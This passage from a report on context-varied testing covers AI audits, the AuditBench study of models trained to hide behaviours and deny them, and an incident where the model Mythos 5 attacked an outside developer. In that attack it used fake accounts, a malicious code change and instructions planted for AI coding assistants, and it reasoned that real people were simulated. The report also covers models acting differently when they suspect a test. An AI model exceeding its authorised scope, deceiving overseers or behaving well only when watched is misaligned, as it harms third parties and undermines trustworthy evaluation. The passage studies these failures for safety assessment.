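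Casper and colleagues add that developers can train a model to pass known test prompts, as with the runway detector's test images. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by creating unearned trust. They respond to companies' worries about leaks by suggesting that auditors could run their programs remotely without being able to copy the weights, or work on the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. They consider deeper access necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

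Le Merrer and Tredan accept that auditors need stronger assumptions to get guarantees, but note that an auditor facing an uncooperative company can rarely choose the level of access. Auditors may also have to rebuild methods that use the model's internals whenever the company changes its system, and each disclosure enlarges the "audit attack surface", the company's opportunities to manipulate the result.

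Le Merrer and Tredan support this with results from other researchers. Fukuchi and colleagues showed that a company asked for a sample of its data can pick one that passes a fairness test and that the auditor cannot tell from an honest sample. Yan and Zhang showed in 2022 that if a company declares what family of models it uses, an auditor can choose questions that stop it from later switching to an unfair model that gives the same answers to those questions. Godinot and colleagues found in 2024 that this protection fails in practice for models with very many parameters, because they are flexible enough to repeat the audited answers and change the rest. Le Merrer and Tredan conclude that auditors need legal powers to verify what companies tell them, for instance by obtaining data directly from the companies' servers.

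A steering audit of the credit model depends on the bank handing over the same weights that it uses for customers. A prompt test doesn't, but the bank could train its model to ignore the word "female" while leaving it sensitive to names. The best protection seems to be using steering to decide where to look, then confirming the result with realistic profiles sent to the live system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit for a similar reason, arguing that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee fails if the system can recognise an audit and behave differently, as cars did in the diesel emissions scandal and as some language models may do. The next section covers this problem.

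### What deeper access has added in practice

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare current outside testing to asking a machine whether it is safe. They list steering vectors among the methods that evaluators could use with partial access to a model's layers. They consider on-site inspection best but not yet feasible, and warn that remote access puts companies' models at risk of theft. They support their case mainly with what the methods could reveal.

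In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much such methods help. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

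| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a second model that writes many varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |

White-box tools helped with some targets. The average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with these tools for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. For models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. The best tool needed no access to the internals, but it required a way to make the model continue raw text, which an ordinary chat window does not offer.

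The results depend partly on the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often neglected a tool, mistook noise for evidence or failed to turn good evidence into the right guess, so a stronger investigator might get more out of the same access. The hidden behaviours were also artificial, and the investigator did not know what to look for. An investigator with one specific question, such as whether gender affects a credit rating, has an easier task and may gain more from steering.

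## Changing what a language-model agent is told about its situation

The credit model in the previous section read a profile and gave a rating. A language-model agent works in a loop: it reads its instructions, runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, sometimes for hundreds of steps. For an agent, a context variable can be a sentence in its instructions or notes about, for example, who owns the computer it is attacking or what a piece of code is for. A tester can change such a sentence as easily as the gender in a profile and watch what the agent does. But the agent may infer more from the new sentence than the tester intended, including that someone is testing it.

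### An attack outside the exercise

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running exercises in which models had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and some safety filters off. On 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

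In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found a project by a developer unconnected to the exercise. It submitted a malicious change to the project, created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it, and tried to trick AI coding assistants with planted instructions. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. AISI (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm.

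In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the organisers had invented them for the exercise. The model may have attacked because it mistook real people for simulated ones. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

### Replaying the attack with edited notes

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. They used compaction, a routine step in long tasks. When the record of a task grows too long for the model to read, the software replaces it with a summary of the work so far, and the agent continues from that summary. Editing the summary therefore changes what the agent is told about everything that came before.

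1. Take a summary from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change. Replace misleading words, such as "personas" with "people".
2. Add up to 16 further edits suggesting or stating that the developer is a real person with no link to the exercise.
3. Let the agent continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access, run by another Anthropic model, Opus 5, makes up a realistic result for each command.
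4. Have Opus 5 classify the run. It counts as a continued attack if the agent completes, attempts or prepares a harmful action against the developer.
5. Separately, give the model the same summary and ask it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it is in scope.

Some of the edits add the facts that the network is the live public internet, that the account is older than the exercise, that the attack would affect real people, and that the developer is not an authorised target. Other edits correct bad inferences. The original summary described the developer as an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for Anthropic's coding tool, and the edited summary describes the developer only as a user of that tool. Another edit makes clear that no machine in the exercise installs the project's software, so the attack could not reach the hidden text.

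The team ran each model 25 times at each even number of edits from 0 to 16, or 225 times per model. For 2 to 14 edits, they drew different combinations of edits at random. Across ten models, the attack continued in 42% of the runs.

### The facts did not lower the attack rate

Mythos 5 attacked as often with the edits as without them. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

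When changing a context variable has no effect on a model's actions, the model may have missed the change. That is unlikely here, because the edits did change how Mythos 5 answered direct questions. With about four edits, it already said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, though its actions had not changed.

This result has two limitations. First, the attack rate started near 100% and stayed there, so it can't show whether the edits weakened the tendency to attack. They may have reduced something like the classifier's margin from the section on combined changes without bringing it below zero. The yes-or-no measure also counts an agent that only prepared an attack the same as one that carried it out. Second, the edited summary still contained the plan of attack. Its next steps included submitting the malicious change, with a note that this would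 not reach the hidden text, and it mentioned switching to permitted targets only if the GitHub route stalled. The replays therefore test whether new facts make an agent abandon a plan already under way, not whether it would have started the attack if it had known those facts.

An explicit prohibition had a much larger effect. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 edits, the number of runs that continued the attack fell from 25 to 3. They emphasise the three remaining runs, which is reasonable because an agent that ignores a plain prohibition 12% of the time is dangerous. They also note that such an instruction would often come from the user or the system's operator, not from a summary. But the drop is the largest effect of any change they report for Mythos 5, and it suggests that the model responded much more to an order than to the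 facts that justify it. Since the prohibition was added to the other edits, the comparison doesn't show what effect it would have had alone.

Other models showed the same mismatch between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked under conditions in which they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the mismatch depended on the question. When the team asked only whether the developer was real, the mismatch remained clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but was slight or absent in the others.

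### A condition that changes during the run

What an agent says about its situation can change as it works, whereas a simulator setting such as time of day stays fixed until the tester changes it. In the 25 runs with all 16 edits, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 the same questions after every turn. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the developer was simulated and that attacking was useful for the task.

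New evidence doesn't seem to explain the shift. Opus 5 reviewed the commands and results from these runs without seeing the agent's reasoning. It judged that they counted against a link between the developer and the exercise in 18 runs, were neutral in 6, and supported a link in 1.

The answers also relied on poor arguments. The team listed 15 that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared when they asked whether the developer was real. Mythos 5 cited the settings file in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers use AI tools. In 12% it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although the year was 2026. It also argued that the developer must be part of the exercise because a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger. This argument assumes that the attack was the intended solution.

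All the invalid arguments led to the conclusion that let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task. The one-sided errors and the shift during the runs fit this explanation, but the team had no access to the training data and describes its evidence about the cause as relatively indirect. The plan left in the summary could also have contributed by making the attack look already decided, so that the model then found reasons for it.

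### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day as AISI. The two teams had shared findings while they worked, so their agreement is not fully independent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with the model. Anthropic described the model's conduct as severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

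XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better, which could be because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit better training, because the newer Anthropic models wrote about being in a test far more often. A company has an obvious interest in crediting its training, and AISI, which had left the internet connection on, has some interest in drawing attention to the model. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, is due to review the transcripts.

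Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being wrongly told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though the notes gave it reason to treat its targets as real. The models and tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that correcting a false statement in the instructions won't always prevent such attacks.

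### The same kind of work for a different purpose

A tester can also vary the stated purpose of the work. For example, a tester might want to know whether an agent does worse work on projects it has doubts about. The tester could take 200 coding tasks of similar difficulty and present half as safety research and half as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. If the tasks weren't matched for difficulty, a lower score on safety research could just mean that the safety tasks were harder.

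Suppose the agent completes 40 of the 100 safety tasks and 60 of the 100 capabilities tasks, while a second agent completes 50 of each.

The second agent serves as a control. If the safety tasks had been harder to code, it should have done worse on them too. Its equal scores on the two kinds of task suggest that the matching worked and that the first agent's gap comes from something about that agent. This argument would be weaker if the second agent had completed very few tasks of either kind, because its scores could not have differed much.

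The gap still wouldn't show why the first agent did worse, because the framing is hard to separate from the content of the work. Some safety research looks harmful however it is labeled, such as training a model to deceive people so that researchers can study deception. A tester could separate the two by having the agent write the same piece of code each time and changing only the stated purpose. If the gap remained, the tester could add a good reason why the work is safe. If ethical doubts cause the drop, adding that reason should raise the score, much as turning off shadows steadied the TaxiNet aircraft.

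### When a detail suggests a test

Unlike a pedestrian classifier shown a scene at dusk, a language model may treat an unusual detail as a sign of a test. Its behaviour may then change because of that inference and not because of the detail itself. Statisticians call this confounding.

For a given version of the instructions d, let s(d) be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. Let a₁(d) be the rate of misconduct in those runs and a₀(d) the rate in the others. The overall rate is

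A(d) = s(d) a₁(d) + [1 − s(d)] a₀(d).

Changing d can affect all three quantities, but a tester who only counts misconduct measures just A(d). In this invented example, the tester runs each version 100 times.

| Instructions | Runs with suspicion | Attacks in those runs | Other runs | Attacks in those runs | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target not described | 20 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 40% |
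| Target described as a real person | 70 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 15% |

The attack rate fell from 40% to 15% with the description, but among runs in which the model did not suspect a test, it attacked half the time under both versions. On a simple reading, the whole improvement came from suspicion and would disappear in real use if the model had no reason to suspect a test there.

Even this reading could be wrong, because suspicion may arise mostly in runs where the model thinks carefully about its situation. The 30 runs left in the bottom row would then be the least careful ones, and without the description they might have attacked far more than half the time. In that case the description did restrain them, and comparing only the unsuspecting runs hides its effect.

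Two suspicions an agent may have about its situation tend to bias test results in opposite directions. If the agent thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may attack because nobody can get hurt, and the test then overstates the danger. The test understates the danger if the agent holds back because it recognises that its conduct is being tested.

### Measuring the suspicion

Researchers mostly look for signs that a model suspects a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Järviniemi and colleagues did this in a broader test with 100 invented hacking exercises, again in a simulator. Each exercise began with a summary of many hours of failed attempts, and the team recorded whether the model turned to an unrelated third party. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested.

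The 2% figure may be too low, because a model needn't write down everything that affects its behaviour. The team also asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise had been for, and 45% of its answers said it was at least partly a test of conduct. This figure may be too high, since the question can prompt the model to think of something it might not have considered while working. The gap between the two figures shows how imprecise these measurements are.

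This problem probably doesn't explain Mythos 5's high attack rate, because suspecting that its conduct was being tested would more likely have lowered the rate than raised it. A more serious worry is that it may have thought the replay was a simulation. But it considered in only 9% of the replays whether its command results were simulated, while it attacked in all 25 runs with the full set of edits.

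The method works much less well for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of the broader test's runs, Astra's reasoning included a statement that the command results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replays. Transformer, a news outlet on AI policy, notes that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, so even this high count may miss some runs in which it suspected fabrication.

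A more convincing simulation would help, and AISI says it is working on this. A tester could also change the model's suspicion directly, either by stating that the environment is real or by steering the model's internal representation of a test, as the credit audit did for gender. Such a statement is unrealistic, because real tasks rarely come with a reminder that they are real. Steering may again create internal states that no prompt would produce.

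Discarding the runs in which a model suspects its situation is fake would be unsafe even if suspicion could be measured perfectly. Models sometimes have the same suspicion in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models raised the idea of a simulation in 0.76% of real internal use, and in the July attack a model treated real people as simulated. Misconduct in a run where the model calls its surroundings fake is therefore still evidence about what it might do outside a test.

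### What a null result can show

The broader test produced two zeros, and they mean different things.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to a third party | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
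| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. It delivered no attacks in these exercises, but it might do so where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5, which also delivered none, mostly gave the right reason for stopping. However, the newer Anthropic models suggested much more often than Mythos 5 did that they might be in a test of their conduct, so Opus 5.5 might behave differently in work that it doesn't take for a test. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low because in 153 of its 200 runs, it reached its text-processing limit before the exercise was over.

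A 0% result can also depend on who designed the test. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked more often than Sol. AISI measured whether models delivered malicious code to an outsider, which is a more extreme step than going beyond the target, so its measure can't explain Astra's higher rate. The exercises differed, and Astra's suspicions about them may have differed too. It may have behaved well in OpenAI's test because it recognised a test, or attacked in AISI's because it thought the results were fabricated. According to Transformer, Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that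 the model's awareness of being tested made Apollo's results much less useful.

A null result for a single detail is informative if the model registered the detail, its behaviour could have changed in either direction, and the detail didn't also alter its suspicions. AISI's replays of Mythos 5 meet the first condition well, but the attack rate could not have risen, and the yes-or-no measure could have hidden a partial fall. Starting the replays earlier, before the model had settled on its plan, would probably lower the attack rate and make each fact's effect easier to see.

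## What varied-context tests can and cannot prove about failure rates

Opus 5.5 attacked nobody in 300 runs of simulated exercises, but its true attack rate could still be above zero. The same goes for any system that has passed all its tests. How high its failure rate could still be depends mainly on the number of tests.

### What a run of passes establishes

Suppose a system fails with probability P each time someone uses it. A tester runs n independent tests, drawing their conditions from the operational model. The chance that the system passes all of them is

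(1 − P)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nP).

By convention, the tester rules out every value of P for which this chance is below 5%. At the borderline, e^(−nP) = 0.05, so nP = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and

P ≈ 3/n.

The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 3/n.

| Failure probability to establish | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 10⁻⁴, the limit for missing the runway | 30,000 |
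| 10⁻⁹, the limit for losing the heading | 3 billion |

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) trace the same formula to the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. The standard uses the formula to calculate how far a car with automatic emergency braking must drive without braking unnecessarily.

The test allows no failures, so it often rejects good systems. A system with half the permitted failure rate has a 78% chance of failing at least once in the required number of tests. A tester can instead allow one failure, which raises the number of tests needed for a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ from 30,000 to about 47,000. The tester has to decide this in advance because, as Betschinske and colleagues explain, extending a test after a failure increases the chance of accepting a bad system.

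The tests must also be independent. If the runway detector passed on all 3,488 real images set aside for its certification team, and each image counted as an independent test, its failure probability per image would be below 0.09%. But the images come from only nine flights, and counting each flight as one test gives a limit of 28% per flight. For Opus 5.5, treating all 300 runs as independent gives a limit of 1%, which would still allow 10,000 attacks in a million similar tasks. But the runs came from 100 exercises, so if runs of the same exercise tend to end the same way, the limit is closer to 3%.

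Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated what happens when an assessor is not sure that tests are independent. They allowed each result to depend on the one before and looked for the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs. With more passes, this confidence rose at first but eventually fell towards zero, because lasting conditions, such as weeks of dry weather, can produce a long run of passes even from a system that fails too often overall. This is a worst case, and it doesn't mean that extra tests do harm. It does suggest that varying the context on purpose has an advantage, because the tester doesn't have to wait for the weather to change.

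### Fewer tests in exchange for assumptions

Random testing is inefficient when most uses are easy. Suppose all of a detector's failures occur beyond 3 miles, and the operational model gives those distances 1% of the weight. To keep the overall failure probability below 10⁻⁴, the detector must fail in less than 1% of cases beyond 3 miles. The tester can establish this with 300 passes at those distances, 99% fewer than random testing would need.

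The saving from importance sampling depends on the assumption that all the failures are beyond 3 miles. The 300 tests give no evidence about shorter distances, where a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would exceed the limit. Ruling that out with random tests would take about 15,000 of them, so the tester needs some other reason to trust the detector at short range, such as a law of optics, a proof or a surrogate model's assumption that similar conditions give similar results.

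Betschinske and colleagues describe another way to reduce the number of tests, by splitting the failure into a trigger and a response. Suppose a car is allowed to fail to brake for an obstacle at most once in a million kilometres. Testing this directly takes three million kilometres without a failure. If traffic records show that obstacles appear at most once every 1,000 kilometres, the car meets the limit if it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. About 3,700 staged encounters without a failure would establish this, if the tester allows a 2.5% chance of error in each of the two estimates, the obstacle rate and the failure rate. But the staged encounters have to resemble real ones, and the records have to come from the kinds of road the car will use.

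Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulation and staged scenarios. They concluded that each is missing steps or has other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

### A condition that nobody listed

Suppose a tester has measured a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ over all the listed conditions, and the estimate is perfect. An unlisted condition, such as low sun on a wet road, occurs in 1% of uses and causes a failure in 5% of those. It adds

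0.01 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁴,

which is five times a budget of 10⁻⁴. Further tests of the listed conditions would not reduce this figure or reveal it. For a condition that causes failure 5% of the time to use up no more than a tenth of the budget, it would have to occur in fewer than one in 5,000 uses.

This problem affects simulators and edited images more than tests in real use. A simulator includes only the conditions that someone programmed, so if nobody programmed low sun on a wet road, even a billion simulated tests would not include it. In real use, the condition occurs whether or not anyone has listed it, and about 6,000 randomly chosen uses would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure it causes. A modest random field test is therefore a useful check on a much larger simulated test, even when the field test is too small to establish the required failure rate.

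A condition can also stay hidden in data the tester already has. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a recent version of the object detector YOLO on a public collection of driving images and compared how many people it detected in different conditions.

| Conditions | People in the images | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 24,650 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% |
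| Rainy, night | 375 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 22.7% |

The detector found only 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Leaving those people out would change the overall detection rate by just 0.04 percentage points, so nobody could have noticed the problem from that rate alone. The sample is small, but if the 22 outcomes were independent, the 95% range would be about 8% to 45%, still well below the overall rate. Herd and colleagues could separate these cases only because the images came with labels for weather and time of day.

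### Simulators and edited images

In the self-driving car tests described earlier, more than a third of the failures found in simulation did not recur on a real track. Such false alarms waste engineers' time, but a safety claim depends more on how often cases that are safe in simulation turn out to be unsafe on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* and call hazards that a simulator misses potentially catastrophic.

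The comparable figure for edited images comes from SeFaR, whose classifiers judged that 8.7% of driving edits no longer showed the required situation. Even if the true rate of such edits were 1%, it would be 100 times a failure limit of 10⁻⁴.

Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated and a real estimate into three parts: chance variation in the simulated tests, chance variation in the real ones, and the simulator's bias. Running more simulated tests reduces only the first. In their invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The team wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%, still short of the target, and the simulator passes only after the team improves it.

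The team then runs 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and gets a 95% range of 2.7% to 3.0%. This narrow range applies only to the failure rate in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone give a range of about 1.8% to 5.0%, and the permitted difference of 2 points is much larger than the width of the simulated range.

The method becomes much harder to use when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, 500 road tests would probably produce no failures, and by the 3/n rule that result would rule out only rates above 0.6%. Showing from test results alone that a simulator's bias is smaller than 10⁻⁴ takes tens of thousands of real tests, which the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues accept that small road samples aren't enough and suggest adding evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics.

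### When the mix of conditions changes

An operational model can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. If a system fails 5% of the time in a condition that makes up 0.1% of its use, the condition contributes 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability. If the owner starts a night service and the condition's share rises to 1%, the contribution becomes 5 × 10⁻⁴, even though the system has not changed. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks as other causes of change.

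Varied-context tests have an advantage over a single overall score when the share of each condition changes. A tester who has kept a failure rate for each condition can multiply the old rates by the new shares and add the results to get the new overall rate without running more tests, as in the example of the commuter's car and the delivery van. Reweighting fails if something changes within a condition, such as when a new kind of electric scooter appears on the streets at dusk. It also requires someone to notice that the shares have changed.

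### After retraining

Salako and Muhammad say that their results apply only between significant software updates, which include further training and even a change in the threshold at which a classifier raises an alarm. In principle, each such update resets the count of passes to zero. Littlewood and Strigini explain why in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), where they point out that a repair can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be.

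For neural networks this is a practical problem, because retraining can change every weight. Salako and Muhammad cite statistical methods that let a developer carry over some of the earlier evidence by arguing that a new version is probably no worse than the old one. That argument would have been wrong for one TaxiNet network, which got worse overall when the team retrained it with extra images of a known weak spot.

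Simulated tests are worth keeping because, unlike road and flight tests, they are easy to repeat after each update. A company that updates its network every month and needs 30,000 independent real uses to test each version must complete about 1,000 a day.

### Why testing cannot establish one in a billion

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait, on average, over a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

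They also considered finding and repairing faults until the trend indicated a low enough failure rate. They fitted trends to data from six programs and calculated that the last fault needing repair would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. The total testing time was 22 times the system's current average time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130.

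Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an assessor can expect after t hours without a failure. For someone who starts with no relevant beliefs about the system, the probability of getting through another s hours is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of lasting a million is about 0.1%. They conclude that an assessor who wants to be confident of a million hours after testing for a thousand must already have believed, before testing, that the system would last close to a million.

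Such requirements are not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Test time is less of an obstacle now that simulations can run on many computers at once. At one second per test, three billion tests take 95 years on one computer and three and a half days on 10,000. But these tests would measure the simulator's failure rate. To apply that rate to an aircraft, an engineer would need to know that the simulator's errors, the unlisted conditions and the mistakes in the operational model together add less than one failure in a billion uses, which no feasible amount of flying could establish.

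Littlewood and Strigini thought software was harder to assess than a bridge partly because it lacks an identifiable "stress" that an engineer can increase. If a bridge holds twice its normal load, that is good evidence that it will hold the normal load. Context variables such as haze give neural networks a similar stress, since a tester can try thicker haze than the system will ever meet. But the inference is less reliable than it is for a bridge, because a network can pass a harder test and still fail an easier one. In the haze study, one network mislabelled a truck in thin haze and recognised it again in thicker haze.

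### Starting from earlier evidence

One reply to this argument is to use evidence from outside the tests, such as the record of the team that built the system. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results. The assessor states how likely each failure rate seemed before testing, and the calculation updates those probabilities using the results. But few people can honestly specify a probability for every possible failure rate.

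Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who might say only "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵". Many sets of beliefs fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. It builds on *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

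Let a be the initial confidence that the failure probability is at most a target g, and let b be the larger limit that the assessor wants to claim. In the worst case, a good system fails at exactly the rate g, and a bad one at a rate barely above b, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After n passes, the confidence that the failure probability is at most b is

a(1 − g)ⁿ / [a(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ].

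This is a formula from Salako and Muhammad in simpler notation. With g = 10⁻⁵ and b = 10⁻⁴, it gives the following numbers of tests.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵ | Passes needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 94% | 2,100 |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs slightly more tests than the 3/n rule requires. One who starts with 94% needs far fewer because they are already close to the 95% target. For a limit of 10⁻⁹, an assessor who is 90% sure the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻¹⁰ still needs about 830 million passes to reach 95%.

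The initial confidence also needs a justification. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, an assessor with no other information should give the next project a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. Eight successes would justify 90% confidence in the ninth project. But a project counts as a success only if its system achieved a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰, which testing could not have confirmed either.

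Salako and Muhammad studied a classifier that can either raise a false alarm or miss a hazard. In one version of their analysis, the assessor must allow for the possibility that a good classifier never makes one of these errors. A single error of that kind then reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no number of later passes restores it. If the assessor can show that even good classifiers sometimes make both kinds of error, confidence can recover, though slowly. In one example with an enormous number of tests, recovery takes about a thousand times as many passes as it would if the assessor had ignored the type of error. A test log should therefore record the type of each failure.

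### Adding a second system

If two systems must both fail before anything bad happens, each can be much less reliable than the combined system. If their failures were independent, two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 100 would both miss only one in 10,000.

Butler and Finelli argue that testing can't establish this independence either, because the tester would have to measure how often both fail together, which is the rare event in question. In Knight and Leveson's experiment on ordinary software, 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

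Context tests can measure part of this effect. Suppose both detectors fail only at dusk, which makes up 10% of use, and each misses 10% of pedestrians then. Each still misses 1% overall. But even if their failures at dusk are independent of each other, the chance that both miss a pedestrian is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻³,

ten times the figure for full independence. A tester who varies the light will discover that the detectors share a weakness, and the engineers can replace one of them with a radar.

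Littlewood and Rushby proposed a different arrangement, which pairs a complex system with a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. Suppose the complex system fails once in 10,000 uses, and the assessor thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the backup has any fault. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁷. The calculation is simple, but *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* points out that the system's true failure probability will generally remain unknown. The multiplication is valid only if the assessor's doubts about the two parts are unrelated, and they would be related if both parts relied on the same mistaken requirement. A neural network would make a poor backup, because hardly anyone would claim that one is free of faults. It could instead be the complex part, with a short conventional program checking its outputs.

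Engineers can also design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British guidelines for nuclear power did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants needed separate safety mechanisms to achieve a lower failure rate.

### Watching the system in use

An operator can also start with a small deployment and expand it as evidence accumulates. The formula t/(t + s) gives higher probabilities over short periods. After 20,000 hours without a failure, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 is 95%, and each successful period supports a slightly longer one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case versions of such predictions. Starting small exposes fewer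 people to a bad system early on, but it does not establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ before deployment.

It is safer to start in "shadow mode", in which the network runs in a vehicle without controlling it. Herd and colleagues propose counting successes and failures separately for each combination of conditions. If the vehicle is 80% sure that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather. Mistakes about the conditions can distort the results. When Herd and colleagues deliberately credited some clear-day detections to fog at dawn, the network's estimated performance in fog rose noticeably, because there was so little real evidence to outweigh them.

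It can also be hard to tell whether the system was right. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation. The simulator's errors then affect the field data.

### Using the results without a failure rate

Rejecting a system takes far fewer tests than accepting one. If a system with a failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁴ fails three of its first 100 random tests, the chance of so many failures at the permitted rate is less than one in a million. Accepting the system would take 30,000 passes. Tests that target difficult conditions can't reject a failure rate this way, but one confirmed failure disproves a claim that the system handles every condition in its operational design domain. The tester doesn't need an operational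 model for this, and can check a failure found in simulation by repeating it on a track.

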